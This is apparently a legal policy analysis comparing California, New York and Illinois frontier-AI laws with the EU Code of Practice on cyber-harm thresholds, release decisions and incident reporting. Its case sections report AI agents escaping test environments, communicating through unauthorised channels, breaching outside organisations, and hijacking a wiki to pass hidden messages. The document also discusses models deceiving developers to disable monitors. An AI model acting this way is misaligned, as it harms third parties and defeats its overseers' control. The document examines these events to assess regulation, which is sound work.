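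New York has had two versions of its law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the legislature passed the bill in June 2025 and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, then signed negotiated amendments on 27 March 2026. The first version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), had a higher casualty figure than the second and applied to developers based on their spending on computing power rather than their revenue. It also covered some smaller models trained on the output of a larger one. The amending act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed that version and adopted California's definitions.

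Illinois passed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, with the same figures and revenue test. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that many of the main duties begin in 2028.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, first version | New York, as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
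|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Damage | More than $1 billion | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Test for the main duties, besides a model above 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million | More than $100 million spent on computing power | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
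| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for registration; 1 January 2028 for the framework and audit |
| Ban on release | None | If the risk of critical harm is "unreasonable" | None | None |
| Maximum penalty for breach of the main duties | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

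Further conditions on human oversight, causation and the kind of damage make all these laws narrower for cyber-attacks than the figures suggest.

### What a developer does with the figure

The figure defines the risk that a developer's framework must address. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer has to write, publish and follow a framework covering ten topics. Under section 22757.12(a)(2), the framework must cover how the developer defines and assesses the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to identify models whose capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law therefore leaves the capability thresholds to the developer. These "may include multiple-tiered thresholds", so tiers are optional, whereas the Code requires them for cyber offence.

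New York and Illinois use nearly the same words. New York requires a little more description, since the framework must explain "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, but its law doesn't set a capability threshold either.

Two developers that agree a $1 billion cyber-attack would be catastrophic could still set different thresholds, one at an eight-hour hacking challenge and the other at a 40-hour one, just as they could under the Code. The law sets no test score that would show which is right. The connection between a harm figure and a threshold can be loose. For example, OpenAI's top two cyber tiers are nearly identical despite their very different harm figures.

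The figure also sets only how severe the harm must be. SB 53 covers the harm's probability with the words "foreseeable and material", which it does not define. If one developer estimates a 2% annual chance of a $1.5 billion attack and another estimates 0.1%, the law has no numerical threshold for deciding whether either risk is material. It also doesn't require developers to calculate a probability.

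Several other duties in SB 53 depend on the same definition. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and explain how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, normally every three months. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. They also may not retaliate against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from such a risk.

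Under all these duties, the figure determines what the developer has to write about. If a company found that its model could contribute to a $300 million attack, but reasonably concluded that the damage couldn't exceed $1 billion and that there would be few casualties, it could leave the attack out of its catastrophic risk assessment.

Illinois also requires an independent audit, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as the most notable difference from the other two laws. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year with relevant expertise and no financial interest in the company. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's section on frameworks. The audit could reveal that a company ignored its own cyber threshold, but the law doesn't require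 the auditor to decide whether the company set the threshold at the right level.

### Whether a developer may release the model anyway

SB 53 lets a developer release a model that poses a catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model, but the developer still makes that decision.

An earlier version of the bill made this clearer. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 16 July, describes a duty to publish the reasons for a release that "would pose a catastrophic risk". The drafters evidently expected that some developers might go ahead with such a release. The final law requires summaries of the risk assessments but no longer expressly requires developers to justify the decision.

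Section 1421(2) of the first version of New York's law banned large developers from deploying a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The state's attorney general could seek a court order as well as a penalty. The definition of "deploy" included most internal uses other than training and evaluation, so a company could not have avoided the ban by keeping a dangerous model for its own engineers.

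The figures of 100 casualties and $1 billion determined which harms counted. Even this ban allowed a developer to release a model that could contribute to such harms, as long as the risk wasn't "unreasonable". For example, if a model could contribute to a $5 billion attack but strong safeguards made the attack extremely unlikely, the developer could argue that the remaining risk was reasonable and release the model.

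The amended law has no such ban, but under section 1428 a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The statement must give the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The regulator may require further information, but the statute does not tie the filing to the model's risk. A company that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. Illinois has much the same condition from January 2027.

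Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Hochul wanted the changes because the first version imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", an objection she made in the memorandum she issued when she signed it. The amendments met that objection by aligning the law with California's. Her objection could apply to a phrase such as "unreasonable risk", but it is hard to see how it could apply to the figures of 100 people or $1 billion.

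The first version was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, which was 19 March 2026 counting from 19 December 2025. The ban may therefore technically have been in force for eight days before Hochul signed the amendments that repealed it.

Under any of the current laws, a developer can still bind itself by promising in its framework not to release a model above a certain cyber tier. Releasing one would then breach its duty to follow the framework. In California, the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company with this duty, compared with a maximum of at least 3% of turnover under the AI Act. The company could also change its promise, because SB 53 allows a material change to the framework if the company publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

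### Where 50 people and $1 billion came from

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced an earlier, stricter California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It referred to "mass casualties" without giving a number, and to at least $500 million of damage from cyber-attacks on critical infrastructure. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes part of his veto message, in which he agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe but rejected a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He was objecting to the bill's evidence about AI, and the $500 million figure does not appear in the quoted passage. He then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53.

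Bills in both states soon used higher damage figures. The original New York State Senate print of the RAISE bill, from March 2025, set the threshold at 100 casualties or $1 billion. By July, SB 53 had almost the same threshold, at more than 100 people or more than $1 billion. Both bills measured damage to "rights in money or property", so they probably drew on a common text. SB 53's findings include AI-enabled hacking as a danger but contain no explanation for either number.

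California's legislators lowered the casualty figure to 50 between July and September 2025. The committee's analysis for a hearing on 11 September, also called *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists 13 ways legislators had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. For example, they removed the independent audits planned for 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

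The lower casualty figure isn't on that list, and it would be out of place there because it widens the law. One guess is that it was a small concession to the bill's supporters when most of the other changes favoured its opponents. Another is that nobody fought over the number, because developers set their own capability thresholds either way.

Another change may matter more for cyber-attacks. The July version counted damage from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", while the final law counts only damage from a single incident. Suppose that, as part of one criminal scheme, a model carries out 250 break-ins over six months, each causing $5 million of damage. The total of $1.25 billion would have exceeded the July figure. But SB 53 doesn't define where one incident ends and the next begins, so under the final law a developer could argue that these are 250 incidents, each far below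 $1 billion.

New York and Illinois then adopted California's final wording, including the single-incident rule. Davis Wright Tremaine sees a common state model emerging, which helps companies because they can prepare one framework for all three states. But the states' agreement is weak evidence that the numbers are right, because New York took the figure of 50 when it aligned its law with California's, and Illinois followed both.

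### Amendments and federal pre-emption

California has no built-in process for revising the figures. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but this review doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic risk. SB 53 also doesn't adjust the $1 billion for inflation. If prices rose by 3% a year, $1 billion in 2036 would be worth about $744 million in 2026 money, so the threshold would gradually cover smaller attacks.

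The regulators in New York and Illinois can recommend changes to any part of their laws in annual reports, which begin in 2028 and 2029. In all three states, only the legislature can change the figure.

Congress could override the state figures with a federal law, and SB 53 expressly does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it. WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reports that when Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation. In December 2025, President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself.

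### How past cyber-attacks compare

Three well-known attacks illustrate the scale of $1 billion in damage. None involved an AI model, so the comparison concerns only the size of the harm. The loss estimates include lost business and other costs that may not all count as property damage.

| Attack | Estimated loss | Above $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | More than $10 billion worldwide | Yes |
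| WannaCry, 2017 | Up to about $4 billion worldwide; £92 million for England's health service | Yes for the whole outbreak, no for the health service alone |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | A ransom of about $4.4 million, plus disruption that is harder to price | Probably not |

NotPetya was destructive malware that Russian military intelligence spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it soon reached companies around the world. Tom Bossert, a former White House homeland security adviser, confirmed to Wired that a government assessment put the damage above $10 billion. Even a fifth of that amount would exceed the damage figure. The drug company Merck alone claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers.

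WannaCry was a worm that locked computers and demanded a ransom. Whether the losses from a similar worm would exceed the threshold depends on what counts as one incident. Cyence, a company that models cyber risk, estimated that WannaCry's worldwide losses could reach $4 billion. The UK health department put the cost to the health service in England at £92 million, with about 19,000 cancelled appointments. The losses would exceed the threshold if a developer counted every infected organisation together, but not if it treated the attack on the health service as a separate incident. Counting the whole outbreak seems more natural, because the same worm spread from one victim to the next.

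The attack on Colonial Pipeline shut the pipeline for several days, and drivers queued at petrol stations. The pipeline carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The known direct losses were far below $1 billion, and no mass casualties were reported. A similar attack would therefore probably fall short of the state figures, but under the Code it would be an attack on critical infrastructure, which signatories must always consider.

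The casualty figure is much harder for a cyber-attack to reach. None of these three attacks is known to have killed or seriously injured more than 50 people. Deaths from attacks on hospitals are difficult to count, since a diverted ambulance may lead to a patient's death days later. In *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay estimated that ransomware attacks on US hospitals killed between 42 and 67 patients in the Medicare insurance programme from 2016 to 2021. The upper estimate is above 50, but it combines deaths from many separate attacks.

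Most cyber cases will probably depend on the damage figure. Lowering the casualty figure from 100 to 50 would not have changed the result for any of the three attacks. After NotPetya, a developer would struggle to argue that an attack costing more than $1 billion is unforeseeable.

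## Which rules tell a developer more clearly what to do

Under SB 53, California's law, a cyberattack that causes more than $1 billion in damage counts only if the model also did one of three things: gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or committed a cyberattack or certain crimes "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Helping a person hack is not on the list. If military officers used a model to write malware like NotPetya and released it themselves, the attack would probably fall outside the definition, even if it caused $10 billion in damage.

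A rule with a precise casualty or damage figure can still leave a developer unsure what it must assess before releasing a model, when it must hold the model back, and what it must report afterwards and how soon.

### What to assess before release

Every signatory to the EU Code has to assess cyber offence for each covered model, although the wording leaves open which attacks to study. Under SB 53, what a developer must do depends mostly on its own framework. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that the law sets no minimum standard, so a company could write that it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. Publishing that would be embarrassing, but ARI is probably right that SB 53 sets no required test score or number of tests that would rule it out.

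California's law is clearer about what a developer may leave out. Only attacks without meaningful human oversight count, so on cyber the developer mainly has to assess whether the model could do enormous damage largely by itself. It doesn't need to test how much the model helps novices, which matters a great deal under the Code. It can also disregard information that is publicly available in much the same form, such as in a textbook, unless the other source is itself a foundation model.

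The phrase "meaningful human oversight" is much less clear. Suppose a criminal gives a model one instruction in the evening, and it breaks into 40 companies overnight. The attack probably counts as lacking meaningful oversight, because the criminal started it but didn't supervise it. It probably wouldn't count if he woke every two hours to approve the next ten targets. SB 53 doesn't define the phrase or specify whose oversight matters, and New York and Illinois use the same wording.

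ARI also complains that nobody systematically checks whether developers keep their commitments. The annual audits in Illinois will partly address this, but developers won't learn from them which tests to include.

### When a release must stop

None of the three states requires a developer to hold back a model because of the harm it could cause. ARI points out that a Californian developer that discovers a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use has no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. ARI preferred New York's RAISE Act, but it was describing the first version, which banned unreasonable risks. The legislature has since repealed that ban.

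This law is clear enough for a lawyer to explain in a minute, but it gives very little help to an engineer deciding how to respond to an alarming test result.

The Code forbids a signatory to proceed until it has found the risk acceptable, but it sets no harm figure and leaves the company to decide what "acceptable" means. The state laws do set a harm figure, but they don't require a developer to stop.

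The AI Office can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam predicts that corrective orders will outnumber major fines in the first year of enforcement. He thinks that having to stop using a system until its compliance is proven could hurt more than a fine. His prediction is about the AI Act as a whole, but if it also holds for models, some developers will learn where the limit is only after crossing it.

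### What to report, and how soon

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
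- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition fits cyber-attacks badly. It refers to AI systems, although Article 55 concerns models, and a break-in counts only if it leads to one of the listed harms. DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined, and *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* notes that it is hard to judge consistently when an incident becomes serious. The Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems offers some help. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), it considers how significant the damaged property is and whether the damage is permanent. But the guidance doesn't cover general-purpose models.

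Measure 9.3 of the Code replaces "without undue delay" with reporting deadlines in days, and adds cybersecurity breaches to the incidents covered. SB 53 has its own category, the "critical safety incident", which developers generally have 15 days to report.

| What happens | EU Code, Measure 9.3 | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 15 days, if the harm results from a catastrophic risk |
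| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days | 15 days, if the harm results from a catastrophic risk, or if unauthorised access to weights leads to death or injury |
| A death | 10 days | 15 days, if it results from a catastrophic risk, unauthorised access to weights or loss of control of the model |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days, if the harm results from a catastrophic risk; also for bodily injury after unauthorised access to weights or loss of control |
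| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | No separate deadline | 15 days, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it |
| A critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |

The EU deadlines run from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and they apply even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that the model contributed to the harm. Reporting isn't an admission of wrongdoing. The first report may omit the root cause, but it has to cover the dates, harm, victims, chain of events, model and response, as far as the company knows them. Updates follow at least every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of the company resolving the incident.

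California's SB 53 requires every developer of a frontier model to report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, although the law's penalty clause covers only large developers. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. According to Governor Hochul's office, it requires developers to report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred.

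California is stricter than the EU in one respect. If a model deceives its developer and disables a monitor, but staff catch it before it does any harm, SB 53 may require the developer to report the incident. Measure 9.3 of the EU Code has no category for such an incident, though the signatory may have to update its Model Report.

For most cyber-attacks, though, the Code gives the clearer instruction. Staff can usually tell within days that a model has broken into another company's systems, but they may need months to find out whether the damage exceeded $1 billion.

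### Four cases

The first two cases below are real, and the other two are invented.

| Case | EU Code | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Report within 5 days | Unsettled: depends on whether the agents' behaviour counts as deception |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | Report each breach within 5 days | Probably no report |
| Ransomware attack on hospitals in three countries, $600 million, no deaths | Report within 2 days if the disruption is irreversible, otherwise 5 | No report on these facts |
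| Technically simple fraud, $1.2 billion | Report within 15 days; probably harmful manipulation rather than cyber offence | Unsettled: depends on human oversight, what counts as one incident and the model's contribution |

**Hugging Face.** OpenAI says the attack happened while it was testing several models' hacking skills, and that a research model kept for internal use was mainly responsible. The models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July 2026, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out.

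The Code's term "serious cybersecurity breach" includes cyberattacks, so the five-day deadline applies. Counting from 20 July, OpenAI had until 25 July to send its first report.

OpenAI had earlier warnings, however. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team saw models reaching the open internet in late May, and that an alert in June didn't stop the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into other third-party environments. The deadline for the Hugging Face attack can't have started in May, before the attack happened, but any earlier break-in would have had its own deadline, starting when OpenAI learned of it.

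*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the AI Act required a report on the Hugging Face incident but may not require one for future incidents. The main doubt is whether Article 55 applies to a model its developer never released. The Code is clearer for signatories such as OpenAI, because they have agreed to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development.

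While outside their developer's control, the agents attacked another company, which resembles the conduct California's law describes. But the attack isn't known to have killed or injured anyone or to have caused anything near $1 billion of damage, so only the law's clause on deception might still apply.

Using an unauthorised channel isn't necessarily deceptive, so the answer may depend on whether the agents tried to hide their actions. OpenAI could also argue that the test was meant to provoke such behaviour, though a test of hacking skill isn't obviously a test of deceit. The behaviour would also have to show that the risk of harm above the state figures had materially increased. None of these points is settled. If all of them were decided against OpenAI, its report was due by 4 August.

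Help Net Security reports that three Claude models breached real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. A misconfiguration had left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet. Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July, although the evaluations dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

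Each breach falls under the five-day rule. A signatory may combine similar incidents within the same reporting period, but breaches several weeks apart would need separate reports. The deadline runs from when the signatory learns of a breach, so Anthropic could still have reported an April breach on time if it had only discovered it in July. A company that monitors its models badly therefore gets a later deadline, although the Code also requires signatories to look for incidents in sources such as media reports and research papers.

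California law probably required no report from Anthropic. No deaths or large losses are known, and the clause on deception fits Anthropic's case less well than OpenAI's, because Anthropic's own mistake gave the models internet access.

### What the companies told the Commission

By 31 July the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. An official quoted by The Indian Express said that both companies had informed the Commission before the incidents became public and would provide more information.

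These briefings show that the companies told the Commission about the two cases themselves, rather than leaving it to learn of them from the press. It is unclear whether either company met the five-day deadline, because the officials gave no dates and a briefing may not contain everything the Code requires in a first report. According to Constantin, the AI Office's later formal requests covered, among other things, whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

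The deadlines are hard to apply when nobody can point to any harm, as a separate case shows. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and made about 18,000 posts there to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this. OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September and filed an incident report with the Commission, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

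Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier wouldn't say when the report arrived. Nothing was stolen, so it isn't clear that the takeover was a "serious" breach, which has a five-day reporting deadline. If it was, OpenAI may have missed the deadline, since Reuters found that its leadership had known for weeks before the company said anything publicly. The Next Web describes a more general gap, because a model can behave in ways nobody intended without causing any of the harms that trigger a deadline.

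### The hospitals and the fraud

In the hospital case, a gang uses a released model to break into 30 hospital groups in three EU countries and lock their computers. The gang chooses the targets and negotiates the ransoms. Hospitals postpone thousands of operations, but nobody dies. The average cost is $20 million per group, or $600 million in total.

A signatory would have had to consider attacks of this kind before release, because hospitals are critical systems. After an attack, the reporting deadline depends on whether the disruption is "irreversible". If the hospitals restore everything from backups, the disruption is serious but reversible, and the five-day rule for breaches applies. If some records are permanently lost, the two-day rule probably applies. A sensible company would report within two days either way, since the first report can be incomplete.

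The case falls short of California's figures unless more than 50 patients suffered serious injury, for instance because they were treated too late. Even then, the gang's choice of targets might count as meaningful human oversight. The developer could still make that argument if the attack had hit 60 groups and cost $1.2 billion.

The damage figure might still have affected the developer's work before release. SB 53 covers foreseeable risks, so a developer that foresaw an attack on 30 hospital groups should also have asked whether the same attack could reach 60. It could leave the risk out only if it had good reason to think the damage would stay below $1 billion or that a person would always direct the attack.

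The fraud requires no hacking. Criminals use a model to write messages that convincingly impersonate people's banks, and 400,000 people transfer an average of $3,000 each. The total is $1.2 billion, twice the hospital loss.

Under the Code, this scheme is probably not cyber offence, because it isn't sophisticated and nobody breaks into a computer. It fits better under harmful manipulation, another of the four risks that signatories must always assess, which covers deception aimed at large populations. The losses probably count as serious harm to property, so the company would have 15 days to report them. Judging each victim's $3,000 loss separately would make little sense for a risk that concerns large populations, though a company could argue that no single loss is serious.

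SB 53 expressly includes theft by false pretence, and the loss exceeds $1 billion. Three points remain unsettled:

- **Human oversight.** If the criminals approve each batch of messages, the fraud probably doesn't count. If the model finds victims, writes to them and moves the money by itself, it probably does.
- **A single incident.** The developer could argue that there were 400,000 frauds, each costing $3,000. Legislators removed the words "scheme, or course of conduct" from an earlier version of the bill, which supports this argument.
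- **Material contribution.** Criminals ran such frauds long before language models existed, so the state would have to show what the model added.

Of the four cases, only the fraud exceeds California's damage figure, and its answer depends on more unsettled points than the hospitals' answer. Courts may take a long time to settle those points, because only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties under these provisions.

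### Precise about harm, vague about conduct

The legal theory of rules and standards helps explain this result. Louis Kaplow, in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), argued that the two differ in when somebody works out what the law requires. A speed limit is a rule because lawmakers choose the number before anyone drives, whereas a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard because a court decides afterwards what was excessive. Rules take more work to write than standards but less to follow and apply, so a rule is worth writing when the same situation comes up often.

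A speed limit regulates something the driver controls. Suppose a law instead required drivers to consider any material risk of an accident that kills more than two people. The number is exact, but a driver still wouldn't know whether to do 50 or 80 on a wet road. California's figure similarly defines how large a catastrophe must be, but a developer controls its tests, safeguards and release date, not the damage that attackers cause. The law links those decisions to the damage through the terms "foreseeable", "material", "materially contribute" and "meaningful", all of which are standards.

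The Code also consists mostly of standards, which use words such as "appropriate", "acceptable" and "significantly". Its rules concern conduct and timing, and a compliance officer can put them on a checklist. For example, a signatory must always assess cyber offence, define at least one tier the model hasn't reached, and report a serious breach within five days.

On Kaplow's reasoning, a precise rule seems more useful for releases than for catastrophes. Developers release models several times a year, and each time they must choose tests and decide whether the results are good enough. Billion-dollar cyber-attacks are rare and differ greatly from one another. Yet the state laws apply their figure to catastrophes and let each developer write its own rules for releases. The Code has the same weakness, since it lets each company set its own pass marks.

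The counter-argument is that nobody yet knows enough to write good rules for releases. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), by Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, recommends that regulation of frontier AI start with high-level principles and add specific rules over time, because risks are poorly understood and safety practices are young. Anderljung later served as a vice-chair in the drafting of the Code. The paper's approach depends on close supervision by a capable regulator, which is difficult for an AI Office with 40 people working on AI safety.

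### The case for a harm figure

A figure gives developers a common measure, because two companies that estimate the yearly chance of a cyber-attack causing more than $1 billion in damage are estimating the same thing. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argued that companies should use risk thresholds, defined by harm and probability, to help set capability thresholds, and should rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They also thought regulators should ultimately define the risk thresholds.

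California's law specifies the harm for such a threshold but not the probability. This measure would be much more useful if developers had to publish their probability estimates.

A high figure also keeps the law narrow. The legislature wanted to address serious risks from the most advanced models without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Developers can spend less time on minor breaches and more on preventing disasters, and the Office of Emergency Services won't receive hundreds of trivial reports. But the Hugging Face case shows that the state may then receive no report of an event that reveals a great deal about future risk.

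A figure also leaves the regulator less discretion. California's attorney general can't decide afterwards that a $300 million attack was catastrophic. Under the EU wording, a company has to predict what the AI Office will consider significant. Christoph thinks the Office's choices in its first months of enforcement will shape whether providers treat the Code as a serious framework or a voluntary gesture. A developer whose duties depend on those choices has good reason to want a firmer rule, and Carey's objection about legal certainty applies here.

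But much discretion remains even when a law sets a figure. The developer chooses its thresholds, the attorney general chooses whom to sue, and a court decides whether a risk was material. ARI regards the lack of a minimum standard as one of SB 53's main failings, and quotes Governor Newsom, who signed the law, as saying it "does a little, not enough".

### The case for the EU wording

The EU wording covers serious attacks below any figure that a legislature is likely to choose. The hospital case is the best example, because a developer could fully comply with SB 53 and never have to study or report an attack that closed operating theatres in three countries. Lowering California's figure to $500 million would cover this case, but not one that cost $400 million, and it still wouldn't cover attacks that people direct.

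The Code also connects harm to things a developer can look for in a model. Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of systemic risk, including offensive cyber skills, the ability to work autonomously, and access to tools. It also lists tendencies such as "lawlessness" (disregard for legal duties) and collusion with other models. OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems and communicated through unauthorised channels. A signatory that had used this list to plan its tests would have had reason to look for both behaviours a year before the attack.

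The largest difference is the Code's duty not to proceed after a bad result, which applies even if the company has promised nothing beyond the Code. The duty also applies before release, which matters because both July cases happened during testing.

Critics of the EU approach have good replies. Martino Lena objects to relying on providers' own criteria, and a duty to stop at a limit the company sets itself can be weaker in practice than it sounds. Bastians and Herbosch's doubts about future incidents suggest that even reporting, the clearest part of the scheme, has gaps. The Code's deadlines apply only to signatories, so a non-signatory such as Meta has to work out for itself what "without undue delay" means.

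### One document for both

A single framework can satisfy both sets of rules, but only if it includes everything that either requires. It needs the Code's measurable cyber tiers and safety margin, and SB 53's ten topics. Its cyber scenarios must cover both criminals using the model as a tool and the model acting without oversight. If it mentions 50 casualties and $1 billion, it should make clear that the company also assesses smaller harms. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework does roughly this by putting the word "including" before the Californian figures.

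The publication rules differ more. California requires developers to publish the framework and to describe and justify any redactions as far as security and their other reasons for redacting allow. The EU requires them to give the AI Office an unredacted version and sometimes to publish a summary. A company could maintain one full document and publish a redacted copy. After a material change, it would have to send the new version to the AI Office well before California's deadline for publishing it.

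A single document also has a legal drawback for the company. If it copies a detailed EU safeguard into the framework it publishes in California, the state's attorney general may be able to enforce that safeguard. The company could reply that only the parts on catastrophic risk count, because SB 53 defines a framework that way. A cautious lawyer might still advise publishing less, so trying to satisfy both sets of rules could make the public version vaguer.

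Developers have to report incidents to the EU and California separately, because the authorities and deadlines differ. A company could use one internal form for both reports if it added California's required explanation of why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. SB 53 allows the state to accept compliance with certain federal reporting rules in place of its own, but not compliance with EU rules. A report to Brussels therefore doesn't meet California's requirement, even if it arrives ten days earlier and contains more information.
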